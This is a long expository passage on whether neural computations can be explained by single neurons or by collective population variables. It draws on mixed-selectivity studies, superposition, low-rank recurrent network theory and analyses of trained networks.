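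Johnston and colleagues found that mixed codes in many cases produced orders of magnitude fewer errors than pure codes with the same number of spikes. They also found nonlinear mixing in brain recordings where it would not have helped a linear readout guide behaviour, which suggests that flexibility is not its only use.

Nonlinear mixing alone does not stop the neurons in these codes from having clear roles, because "fires for red squares" is as definite a label as "fires for red". Rigotti and colleagues checked whether each of the neurons they recorded responded to only one of 24 conditions, and found that the neurons responded to more conditions than that.

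### Random mixtures or categories of cells

Even if single neurons don't each represent one variable, they may still fall into a few types. One way to check is to plot each neuron as a point whose coordinates are the strengths of its responses to the different variables. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) distinguishes several patterns in this selectivity space. Random mixing gives one round cloud, while neurons that respond to a single variable form clusters along the axes. In between, neurons can form groups that each have a characteristic mixture. Neurons can therefore mix variables and still fall into categories. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) compares mixed selectivity with and without such categories.

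The best-known evidence for random mixing comes from Raposo and colleagues' 2014 recordings in the posterior parietal cortex of rats. The rats judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both, and answered by choosing one of two ports. Vaccari and colleagues recount that few neurons responded only to the choice or only to the type of stimulus, but a linear classifier could easily decode both from the population's activity.

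Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, came to the opposite conclusion about the rat's orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in valuing options. Their rats smelled a blend of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger, while the side with the larger reward switched every 80 trials. According to a Japanese press release, *適切な意思決定を可能にする神経回路* (2019), a clustering analysis sorted the neurons into nine groups. Neurons that send their output to the striatum, a deeper structure, carried one particular variable, the integrated value of the choice. This finding is harder to dismiss than the clustering because the researchers selected those cells by their connections, not their responses. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* also reports categories of neurons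 in primates, and *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* reports five clusters in rats.

*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, by Posani, Wang and colleagues, is the broadest survey, covering 43 regions of the mouse cortex and more than 14,000 recorded units. The mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, neurons formed clusters only in the primary sensory areas, but clusters reappeared when the team pooled neurons from different areas. In their first preprint, Posani and colleagues reported that a linear readout could make nearly all possible classifications in every region. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 replaced "always high-dimensional" in the title with "highly separable". A press release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Upending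 Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, adds that the researchers could tell with surprising accuracy which region a neuron came from. Stefano Fusi, who co-wrote both this study and that of Rigotti and colleagues, accepts that specialized neurons exist but calls them exceptions.

These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. The studies used different animals, regions and tasks, and a clustering analysis can find only groups that differ in the variables the experimenter varied. Rejecting random mixing is also easier than establishing categories. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* described each neuron in two cortical areas by 16 response measurements and found that neither population matched a random cloud, but such a result leaves open how many groups there are or where one ends. In one paralysed patient,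 Vaccari and colleagues report, different groups of parietal neurons represented movements of the hand and the shoulder, while within each group the side of the body and the patient's mental strategy were randomly mixed. An explanation of that area would have parts at the level of groups but not of cells. (Researchers can test such subpopulations more strictly in recurrent networks, where they can silence a whole group.)

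Labels can also change with time. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that face-selective cells in macaques first use a code suited to detecting a face, then switch together to one for telling individual faces apart. A label based on only one of these periods would fail the requirement that a part's role be stable.

### What mixed selectivity says about parts

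A suitable change of basis removes linear mixing. If two neurons have rates a + b and a − b, half their sum is a and half their difference is b. Linear mixing therefore supports at most the weak claim, because the parts still exist as directions in state space.

A change of basis can also undo nonlinear mixing if the analyst accepts conjunctions as variables. In the two-variable example, weighted sums over enough different neurons can recover a, b and ab separately, and each has a clear meaning. Something similar happens in monkey visual cortex. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* studied a stimulus set with a classification that is not linearly separable. However, a linear readout of the activity of 93 neurons could make all three of the set's defining classifications with over 75% accuracy. The three best readout directions were close to perpendicular, and in that basis each classification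 has its own axis.

Rigotti and colleagues' count of 24 dimensions for 24 conditions gives the strong claim more support, because a description with one axis per condition is no shorter than a list of the conditions. But their method counts any dimension that a readout can use reliably, even if it accounts for little of the total activity. With nonlinear coordinates, an analyst can also describe the same patterns by three variables: the first object, the second object and the task version. More generally, activity can occupy many axes even when few variables are needed to specify a position, according to an essay in The Transmitter.

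*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) does not count mixed tuning alone as evidence for either a low- or a high-dimensional code, because both can produce it. Mixed tuning may also need no special explanation, since there are far more ways for a neuron to respond to a mixture of variables than to only one. In *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained to keep several running totals at once developed neurons that mixed the totals, although nothing in the training rewarded mixing.

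Experimenters can also decode information that the brain may not use. The prefrontal activity would support 16.8 million classifications, but the task required very few. Both objects were still decodable when the monkeys answered wrongly. In another experiment that Vaccari and colleagues describe, macaques judged the direction of moving dots, and parietal neurons also carried information irrelevant to the judgement. Decoding shows what the activity contains at one moment, but a computation is a rule for getting from one state to the next, and two networks with identical mixtures could follow different rules.

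### Superposition as a rival explanation

Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. They usually explain this with superposition, in which each feature keeps a constant meaning but every neuron takes part in several features.

The prefrontal neuron that responded to A and D after C in recall blocks could be an example. If the mixing is dense, the neuron contributes that combination itself, which doesn't reflect a simpler set of underlying features. If the neuron is polysemantic because of superposition, the combination is a by-product of storing many features in too few cells. Hirokawa and colleagues come close to this second reading when they propose that frontal neurons form a sparse and overcomplete representation, meaning one with more features than dimensions.

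The dense responses of Rigotti and colleagues' neurons do not decide between the two. A code could have 24 features, one per condition, each with a random direction across the 237 neurons. Only one feature would be active at a time, which is as sparse as a code can be, yet each neuron would respond in many conditions and the dimensionality would be 24. This would not strictly be superposition, because 237 neurons are enough to give each of the 24 features its own axis. A test for superposition needs more features than neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit and compare the number of units with the number of features, but in a brain they record a small sample of a population of uncertain size.

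Two other measurements better distinguish superposition from nonlinear mixing. Readouts of superposed features get worse as more features become active, but readouts of a dense code that gives each combination its own pattern should not, if they were trained on those combinations. An experimenter can also present two features separately and then together, and compare the joint response with the sum of the separate ones. Superposed patterns add, at least until a nonlinear function acts on them, while nonlinear mixing produces a difference from that sum that is specific to the pair.

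A defender of superposition can count that remainder as a feature too, but the list of features then grows quickly. Six variables with ten values each have 60 single values and a million complete combinations. Well before the list reaches a million features, the description may become longer than the network's own weights, and so no longer meet the requirement of being simpler than the whole.

The distribution of activity along a direction also helps distinguish sparse features from dense variables. Along the direction of a sparse feature, activity is close to zero for most inputs and large for a few. A sum of many dense variables usually has a bell-shaped distribution in almost any direction. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activity as a small number of active features, are used to find the sparse directions, but they work less well on curved codes. Laboratory tasks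 with a few equally frequent conditions are poorly suited to finding sparse features, because features that are rare in ordinary life can be common in the task.

### Shared codes in artificial networks

In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about selective units in artificial networks. They ablated units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for one class was a poor guide to its importance for the network's accuracy. Networks that generalized better also depended less on single directions in their activity. But ablating single units does not distinguish superposition from redundancy. Later work by Matthew Leavitt and Morcos, which *Low-Dimensional Manifolds* cites, suggested that mixed representations could improve generalization and robustness.

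Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, goes further by examining separately how units carry information and how later layers use it. Shu, an independent researcher, divided a layer's units into four fixed, non-overlapping blocks, then changed one thing in the input, such as the background texture of an image. The resulting change in one block matched the remaining units' change for the same image better than their change for other images with the same edit. For language models, Shu changed which name went with which property. Each block separately held a trace of this relation, and the trace carried over to a different kind of question. Shu calls this shared encoding. It is stricter than ordinary distributed coding, in which each block might hold a fragment that is useless without the others.

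The second half of the preprint concerns the readout. For a small edit, the effect on the output is approximately a sum of contributions t₁ + t₂ + …, one from each unit or group, and these can be positive or negative. Shu measures how far they reinforce or cancel one another with the ratio

R = (t₁ + t₂ + …)² / (t₁² + t₂² + …).

R is the square of the total contribution divided by the sum of the squared contributions. Contributions of 3 and 2 reinforce each other and give 25/13, or about 1.9, while 3 and −2 partly cancel and give 1/13, or about 0.08. R also depends on how the contributions are grouped. If 300 channels contribute +1 and 212 contribute −1, the total is 88, and R is about 15 when each channel counts separately but 0.06 when the positive and negative channels form two groups. In 248 of 444 pet photographs, Shu found reinforcement across the 512 channels of an image classifier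 but cancellation between the group of channels with positive output weights and the group with negative ones.

If a group of units opposes the rest, weakening it should strengthen the effect of the edit. Shu chose such groups on one set of inputs, then weakened their response to the edit by 10% on new inputs. The effect increased as predicted in two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and in a vision transformer. In the vision transformer, weakening one group of 384 units raised the average effect of a background edit on one class comparison by 0.00019 logits and lowered it on another by 0.00011. Weakening a second group did the reverse. Whether a group promotes or opposes a factor therefore depends on which output the analyst measures.

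The effects are tiny. In a control on the same vision transformer, random changes to the activity cancelled about as strongly as the texture edits did, so some of the cancellation may happen whenever a network adds up many signed terms. The results are evidence against giving a group of units a permanent label such as "suppresses the background", but not against explaining networks by their parts in general. An account that lists each group's response and the weight each output gives it could remain stable, and a sum of contributions is diffuse, not collective. Finding the right groups is still a problem, because much of the opposition between units no longer showed up when Shu divided them by position or by broad pathway.

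## Computation by a few collective variables in recurrent networks

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) proposed a rule for how the state of a population of neurons with mixed selectivity changes when a monkey must act on one feature of a picture and ignore another. Their explanation uses two directions in state space and does not depend on the role of any particular neuron.

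### Monkeys judging colour or motion

Two macaques, A and F, watched a patch of moving dots for three quarters of a second. The dots drifted mostly in one of two directions and were mostly red or mostly green, and the strength of both signals varied randomly from trial to trial. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated whether to judge motion or colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers in the two contexts. Over 163,187 trials, monkey A's choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the other.

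A common hypothesis was that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the frontal cortex. Mante and colleagues tested this in and around the frontal eye field, an area that helps select eye movements. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that each combined several neurons. Some cells responded to only one variable, but they formed no cluster of their own and shaded into every mixture of choice, context, motion and colour. (Most of the recordings came from separate sessions, so the population state is a composite of averages.)

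The researchers kept the 12 directions in which the activity varied most, then used regression to find four perpendicular axes within them, one each for choice, motion, colour and context. In monkey A, the population state moved gradually along the choice axis as evidence accumulated. The dots also moved it along the motion and colour axes, and it moved farther along each axis when the corresponding signal was stronger.

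This sideways movement hardly depended on whether the feature was relevant. Strong motion in the colour context moved the state further along the motion axis than moderate motion did in the motion context, yet only the moderate motion had much effect on the monkey's choices. Filtering before the frontal cortex could not easily explain this. The motion and choice axes also kept nearly the same direction in both contexts, so context did not appear to turn either axis towards the other. Context mainly shifted the trajectories to a different region of state space. Recordings from monkey F showed the same pattern for motion, but its colour signal looked much like its choice signal, so Mante and colleagues could not rule out early filtering of colour in that monkey.

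### Finding the slow points of a trained network

To find a mechanism that fits these observations, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. Every unit received the motion signal, the colour signal and two context signals, and the output was a single weighted sum of the units' activity. They trained the network to output +1 or −1 at the end of the trial but did not specify how it should do so. The trained network's activity trajectories resembled the monkeys' in most respects, and the network, unlike a brain, could be analysed completely.

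The method for doing so came from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. In continuous time, a network's rule gives the velocity of its state, dx/dt = F(x). Sussillo and Barak define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

which is half the squared speed and equals zero only at a fixed point. A computer starts from many states that the network visits during the task and moves downhill on q from each one. Running the network forwards would find only its attractors, whereas this search also finds saddles. It finds slow points too, where q is small but not zero and the state barely moves during a trial.

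Near such a point x*, a small displacement δ changes approximately as dδ/dt = F′(x*)δ, where F′(x*) is the matrix of derivatives of F. The approximation is useful if the linear term F′(x*)δ is larger than both the remaining drift F(x*) and the terms that depend on the square of δ. Sussillo and Barak call the independent patterns of this linear system its modes.

Sussillo and Barak looked for fixed points in a 1,000-unit network that stored three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by input pulses. They found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had no obvious use. When they gradually strengthened a pulse that flips one bit, the network's state passed closer and closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the neighbouring attractor. This is good evidence that the network uses the saddle to switch between attractors.

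Another of their networks, with 100 units, output the average of the last two pulses, so it had to store two numbers. It developed a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. States on the sheet drifted so slowly that they ran the network for 1,000 seconds to trace the drift, while a normal trial took about 30 seconds. A memory therefore needs to be stable only for as long as the task lasts. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on more complicated ones.

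### The line attractor and the selection vector

In the network trained on the monkeys' task, Mante and colleagues found two lines of fixed points, one for each context. Each line had an attractor at each end, one per choice. Near a fixed point, almost every displacement of the network's state decayed quickly, but displacement along the line persisted. Such a line attractor can accumulate evidence because the displacement each input causes along it remains after the input ends.

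A line attractor alone doesn't explain why only the relevant feature accumulates. In both contexts, a brief motion pulse moved the state along the line by a similar amount at first, but the state settled differently afterwards.

Two numbers are enough to show how this works. Let x be the position along the line and y a temporary displacement away from it. A motion pulse adds 1 to both. A colour pulse adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y. The rules between pulses are

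motion context: dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −y
colour context: dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = −y.

In the motion context, x + y stays constant between pulses because x gains whatever y loses. After a motion pulse the sum is 2, so x rises from 1 to 2 as y decays to 0. After a colour pulse the sum is 0, so x falls from 1 back to 0. In the colour context, x − y stays constant instead, and the outcomes are reversed. Both pulses initially move x by the same amount, but as y decays, the effect of the relevant pulse on x doubles and the effect of the other disappears.

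The weights in the constant sum are (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. Mante and colleagues call these weights the selection vector. In their network it has one entry per unit, and it is the left eigenvector of F′(x*) whose eigenvalue is close to zero. The corresponding right eigenvector is the direction of the line attractor. In each context, the selection vector was parallel to the relevant input and perpendicular to the irrelevant one along the whole line. Context can change the selection vector without changing any connection weight, because the context signal moves the state to a region where the units' nonlinear functions have different slopes, and F′ depends on those slopes.

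The selection vector seems to matter more to the mechanism than the line of fixed points. A network that Mante and colleagues trained only on strong, noise-free signals had a saddle instead of a line attractor. Another, trained with a built-in pressure to decide, had a single attractor in each context and a string of slow points. Both networks selected the relevant input in the same way as the original. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2021), networks that had to remember the context through a delay also developed line attractors. They still performed the task after small changes in the scale of all their recurrent weights. About a fifth of their units responded to both the context and the sensory signals.

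The evidence that monkeys use this mechanism is weaker, because it rests on how closely the recordings resemble the network. One clear difference is that the motion and colour signals fade in the monkeys before the dots disappear but persist in the network. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) describes an early phase of steady accumulation and a later phase with rotational dynamics, which a single line does not capture.

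Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models directly to the monkeys' prefrontal activity. Models in which context slightly changes the inputs did as well as models in which it changes the recurrent dynamics. The 2013 study had concluded that the observed weakening of irrelevant inputs was too small to account for the behaviour, so this result revives an explanation that had seemed unlikely. Both explanations still describe the population as a whole rather than the function of any single cell.

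### One equation for a thousand units

Why can an explanation that leaves out every individual neuron be enough? The simplest case is a rank-one network, whose connection matrix is built from one pair of vectors, m and n. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, worked out the theory for networks with a few such pairs plus random connections. Without the random part, the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i is J_ij = m_i n_j / N, and the total input x_i to unit i follows

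dx_i/dt = −x_i + m_i × (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(x_j).

Here tanh(x_j) is the firing rate of unit j, which levels off at +1 and −1. The sum is the same for every unit i, so the connections can push the state only along m. Any activity perpendicular to m receives no such push and decays as e^(−t), to less than 1% of its initial size after five units of time. What remains is x_i = κm_i, where the single number κ is the amplitude of the activity along m. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by m_i gives

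dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(κm_j).

Thus κ is a collective variable with its own update rule, in which the N individual activities no longer appear. Each activity is κ times a fixed number.

The rule still has one term per unit, but in a large network the sum approaches an average. Suppose the pairs (m_j, n_j) all come from one Gaussian distribution with means of zero and covariance σ. The part of n_j that is independent of m_j averages to zero. Integration by parts turns the rest into σκS(κ), where S(κ), the average of 1 − tanh²(κm), is the average slope of tanh across the units. The rule becomes

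dκ/dt = κ[σS(κ) − 1].

S is 1 when κ is 0 and shrinks as κ moves away from 0 in either direction, because more units approach their maximum rates. If σ is at most 1, the bracket is negative for every nonzero κ, so the activity dies out. If σ exceeds 1, a small κ grows until S(κ) = 1/σ. Because S has the same value at κ and −κ, the network has two stable states and can store one bit.

For example, let m have variance 1, and let n equal 2m plus independent noise of variance 1, so that σ = 2. The stable states are where S(κ) = 0.5, and solving this numerically gives κ = ±1.34. The table compares this network with one where σ = 0.5.

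| κ | Average slope S(κ) | dκ/dt when σ = 2 | dκ/dt when σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | +0.21 | −0.70 |
| 1.34 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | −0.12 | −1.16 |

Silencing one unit of the network with σ = 2 removes a single term, n_j tanh(κm_j)/N, from the sum. At the stable state the terms add up to 1.34, so with 1,000 units the average term is 0.00134. Losing an average term also weakens the feedback that sustains κ, so κ settles about 0.0019 lower, a change of 0.14%. Silencing even a unit with m = 2 and n = 5, both about two standard deviations from the mean, would lower κ by only 0.5%. With 10,000 units each of these effects would be a tenth as large, because a single unit's influence on κ shrinks as 1/N.

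Redrawing every weight from the same distribution changes κ more, typically by about 5% in a network of 1,000 units, and this variation shrinks as 1/√N. Two such networks store the same bit in nearly the same way, even if they have no connection strengths in common. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found the same 1/√N decline in the output error of networks that also had random connections. Those connections add activity in the other N − 1 directions and reduce κ, and strong ones make the activity chaotic. Even then, κ can stay away from zero if the structured part of the connectivity is strong enough.

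### Inputs, accumulation and noise

An external input I_i to each unit changes the condition for a steady state to

κ = (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(κm_j + I_j).

The vector n determines which inputs affect κ, and m determines the resulting pattern of activity. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this to build a network whose output responds to stimulus A but not to stimulus B. They set n equal to A's input pattern and m equal to the output weights. Both stimuli produce large and varied responses in the individual units, many of which have mixed selectivity, but only A moves the state along m. The vectors n and m have the same roles as the selection vector and the line attractor, respectively.

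The same approach can handle context with two pairs of vectors. In one of their tasks, the network had to respond to stimulus A in one context and stimulus B in the other. Each pair detected one stimulus, and the context signal raised the threshold of the pair that detected the irrelevant one. They report that two pairs are also enough for the monkeys' task.

Accumulating evidence requires σ to be close to 1. While κ is small, S is close to 1 and the rule is approximately dκ/dt = −(1 − σ)κ plus the input that n selects. A change in κ then decays with a time constant 1/(1 − σ) times that of a single neuron, which is 100 times longer if σ is 0.99 but only 10 times longer if σ is 0.9. A line attractor of this kind therefore requires a sum over the whole population to be accurate, although no single connection has to be.

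Activity does not always stay close to m. Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied linear networks with rapidly changing random inputs. If all the neurons receive the same few noise signals, the activity stays low-dimensional. If each neuron receives its own noise, the activity spreads over many dimensions, and the recurrent connections shape it along both m and n. But in a rank-one linear network, the weighted sum Σ n_j x_j still follows its own equation, regardless of the noise in other directions. A computation can therefore have only one variable even when the activity is high-dimensional.

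### Networks that add up the words of a review

These examples used artificial signals, but Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found a similar mechanism in networks that process text (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, 2019). They trained four types of recurrent network to classify text as positive or negative, using IMDB film reviews, Yelp customer reviews, and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language work, but the study remains a clear example of reducing a language computation to a few collective variables.

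Plots of individual units were hard to interpret, but the activity of the population was much simpler. In an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in activity on Yelp reviews. The activity of untrained networks spread over many more directions. The researchers ran the search for slow points with no input and found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve that lined up with the output weights. "Great" pushed the state towards one end of the curve and "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it.

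Linearizing around a fixed point separates what a word does at once from what the network retains. After k further words, the remaining effect of a word is approximately

Σ_a λ_aᵏ r_a (ℓ_a · w),

where w is the word's immediate push on the state, ℓ_a determines how much of that push enters mode a, r_a is the direction in which the mode stores it, and λ_a is the fraction that survives each further word. A mode decays to 37% after 1/|ln λ_a| words. For the slowest mode this was about 1,000 words, so λ was about 0.999, and for the next two it was about 100. The average Yelp review had about 175 words. By the end, the slowest mode would keep 84% of the first word's contribution, while a mode that decays over 100 words would keep 17%. For the slowest mode, r pointed along the line of fixed points, and ℓ · w was positive for positive words, negative for negative ones and near zero for neutral ones.

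Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the networks mostly counted positive and negative words. They found this mechanism in nearly all combinations of network and dataset, although the simplest type of network developed an unstable oscillation on Yelp reviews.

The linear description worked well only over short stretches. It predicted the next state with an error of about 10% when it used the nearest fixed point at each step. When the researchers ran one linearized network over a whole review, the errors accumulated and it classified much less accurately than the original. However, a linear network trained from scratch was only about three percentage points worse than the LSTM. A linear system could therefore do most of the task, but the approximation around a fixed point was too inaccurate to replace the trained network.

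Word counting also could not explain how a network handles "not bad", but mechanisms other than counting could account for little of the accuracy on these datasets. On Yelp, the best recurrent network scored 95.84%, against 93.37% for a standard classifier that ignores word order. On the Stanford sentences the gap was about half a point, and on IMDB the classifier beat all four recurrent networks.

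*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) investigated the missing mechanism. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The network again had a line attractor, but also modes that decayed quickly. A modifier briefly moves the network's state along these modes, and while the state is displaced, the words that follow have a different effect. Explaining the effect of modifiers therefore required additional, short-lived collective variables, but not a return to single units.

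Later work also covered more than two categories. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into N categories have attractors that form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. This is consistent with the networks keeping a total of the evidence for each category, since choosing among N totals requires only the N − 1 differences between them.

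### How much a collective variable explains

The rule for κ predicts the effect of damaging the rank-one network, which a catalogue of single-unit effects does not. Silencing a random fraction f of the units reduces σ from 2 to 2(1 − f). With a quarter of the units silent, σ is 1.5 and κ settles at 0.84, and with half silent, σ is 1 and the stored bit disappears. Silencing each of the 1,000 units alone and multiplying the average loss in κ by 500 would instead give a κ of about 0.4 with half the units silent. This estimate is too high because each silenced unit also weakens the feedback that supports the remaining units.

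Like the thousand-unit counter, this network supports only the weak claim. With Gaussian weights, σ and the variance of m determine how κ behaves.

However, a small number of collective variables does not guarantee a short description. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, show that a network built from k pairs of vectors has a k-dimensional subspace that activity never leaves once it is inside. The rule for activity within that subspace has the same form as a feedforward network with one hidden unit per neuron, which can approximate any continuous rule if there are enough neurons. They trained 512 neurons to follow the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. Its equations fit on three lines, but the two sets of weights that link the neurons to the three variables contain 3,072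 numbers. The researchers had the short description because they had chosen the equations beforehand. For a network trained on another task, an analyst might find three collective variables and still have no compact rule for them.

We also learn little about any particular neuron from a collective variable. In the rank-one network, unit i has activity κm_i, where m_i is a random number with no further explanation. The theory can predict the effect of silencing a random tenth of the units, but predicting the effect of silencing a chosen tenth requires their individual weights. The Gaussian average treats all units as interchangeable samples from one distribution. If a trained network contains subpopulations with different statistics, the theory needs a separate average for each, and silencing an entire subpopulation could disrupt one part of a task while sparing the rest.

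## When a population turns out to contain parts

An experimenter can test whether the neurons of a trained network are interchangeable, as the rank-one theory assumes, by replacing them all with new ones drawn from the same distribution and running the task again. This is the most direct test available of whether a computation belongs to the population as a whole or to groups of neurons within it. *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations* (Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, and *Linking task structure and neural network dynamics* (Márton, Zhou and Rajan) describes the full study that followed in 2022.

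### Replacing every neuron

Each neuron in a low-rank network has a few parameters: its input weights, its entries in the vectors m and n, and its output weight. If a rank-one network receives a motion signal, a colour signal and two context signals, each neuron has seven parameters. The network can therefore be represented as a cloud of points in a seven-dimensional space, with one point for each neuron.

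The researchers first train a network at the lowest rank that can do the task. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the cloud of neurons, which keeps only the average of each weight and the covariance of each pair of weights. They then draw a complete set of new neurons from this distribution and connect them by the usual low-rank formula. If the new network does the task as well as the old one, the computation did not depend on particular neurons or on any grouping of them. If it does badly, they sort the original cloud into two clusters, fit a Gaussian to each and draw again, adding clusters until the new networks perform well. Each cluster is a subpopulation, a group of neurons whose weights follow a common statistical pattern.

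A network that passes also has a short description. A Gaussian in seven dimensions has 7 averages and 28 variances and covariances, so 35 numbers replace the 3,584 weights of a network with 512 neurons. Two subpopulations take 71 numbers, 35 for each and one for their relative size.

Dubreuil and colleagues applied the test to standard laboratory tasks. In perceptual decision-making, the network accumulates noisy evidence for one of two answers. In the multisensory version, it combines two sources of evidence. In delayed comparison, it judges which of two frequencies, separated by a pause, was higher. The context-dependent task is the one Mante and colleagues gave their monkeys. In delayed matching, the network reports whether two stimuli separated by a pause were the same.

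| Task | Minimal rank | Minimal number of populations |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual decision-making | 1 | 1 |
| Multisensory decision-making | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed comparison | 2 | 1 |
| Context-dependent decision, two contexts | 1 | 2 |
| Context-dependent decision, n contexts | 1 | n |
| Delayed matching (or non-matching) | 2 | 2 |

A network's rank and its number of populations vary independently. Comparing two frequencies requires two collective variables, one for memory and one for the comparison, but a single random population can carry both. The context-dependent task needs only one variable, yet networks drawn from a single Gaussian cannot do it properly. According to Márton and colleagues, the redrawn single-population networks did worse than the originals on only two of the study's five tasks, the context-dependent and matching tasks.

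A network might score poorly only because one Gaussian fits the cloud badly. The researchers therefore also trained context-dependent networks at higher ranks, then trained the fitted Gaussian further to maximize its performance. The single-population networks still performed worse. In networks that kept strong random connections from before training, redrawing the weights also destroyed correlations between the learned and initial connections, which can lower performance even if groups of neurons play no part. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence for a single population than failing it is for several.

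### Why one population cannot switch

The mathematics behind this result comes from Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*. Take a rank-one network that receives steady motion and colour signals, u and v, and suppose that all its weights average zero. Its collective variable κ then follows

dκ/dt = −κ + cκ + au + bv.

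The coefficient a determines how strongly motion drives κ, b does the same for colour, and c is the feedback that sustains κ. Each is a sum over populations. For motion,

a = Σ_p α_p g_p σ_p,

where α_p is the fraction of neurons in population p, σ_p is the covariance in that population between n and the motion weights, and g_p is the population's average gain, the average slope of its neurons' nonlinear functions (S in the rank-one theory). Strong inputs drive neurons close to their limits and so lower the gain.

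A single population has a single gain, which multiplies a, b and c together. A context signal can make the whole network more sensitive or less, but it cannot change the ratio of a to b. When motion points left and colour points right, such a network gives the same answer in both contexts, and one of those answers is wrong. If the two signals are equally strong and conflict on half the trials, it cannot score above 75%. (A context signal that also pushed κ directly towards one answer could raise this to 87.5%, but no further.)

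The ratio can change with two populations. Suppose that half the neurons link motion to κ, with a covariance of 2, and the other half link colour to κ equally strongly. The signal for the colour context reaches only the motion population, through random weights with a standard deviation of 8. It drives most of those neurons close to their limits and lowers their average gain from about 1 to 0.10. The signal for the motion context does the same to the colour population. If the covariance between n and m is 1.8 in both halves, then c is 0.99 in either context, because one population is always at full gain and the other at low gain.

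The table gives the coefficients for small κ and shows how silencing half the network affects them. Memory is the time over which κ decays, measured in multiples of a single neuron's time constant.

| Silenced neurons | Context | Motion, a | Colour, b | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Motion | 1.0 | 0.10 | 100 |
| None | Colour | 0.10 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Motion population | Motion | 0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
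| Motion population | Colour | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Random half | Motion | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Random half | Colour | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2 |

Silencing a random half of the neurons impairs the network equally in both contexts, and it still favours the relevant signal by ten to one. Silencing the motion population eliminates the response to motion but leaves the colour task partly working. Both interventions silence the same number of neurons, so the difference in their effects is evidence that the network contains distinct parts.

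This network selects by changing how strongly each input acts, whereas Mante and colleagues proposed that context turns the selection vector. *Elucidating the Selection Mechanisms in Context-Dependent Computation through Low-Rank Neural Network Modeling* shows that a rank-one network can only use the first mechanism, and that changing the selection vector takes additional dimensions. The existence of a solution with two subpopulations and one collective variable therefore doesn't show that every network uses it, or that any monkey does.

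Delayed matching also works through gain, but in this task a stimulus changes the gain. In the trained network that the researchers analyzed, one of the two stimuli changed the gain of one population. This created negative feedback from one collective variable to the other, and a cycle appeared in the dynamics while the stimulus was on. The effect of the second stimulus can then depend on the state the network was in after the first.

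### What enough subpopulations can do

A single population is limited in other ways too. Whatever its rank, Beiran and colleagues show, it can have at most two stable fixed points, so it cannot store one of three items as a resting state. Two populations can, even at rank one. Let every neuron in a population have the same weights, and choose them so that

dκ/dt = −κ + tanh(10(κ − 1)) + tanh(10(κ + 1)).

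Each tanh term comes from one population, and a constant input sets the threshold at which that population switches from its lowest rate to its highest. One population switches at κ = 1 and the other at κ = −1. κ rests at the sum of the two terms, which is −2 when both populations are low, 0 when one is low and the other high, and 2 when both are high. Between these stable states are unstable ones at −1 and 1. Each population has an exact role as a threshold, but neither stores a particular item, and silencing either one leaves the network with only one stable state.

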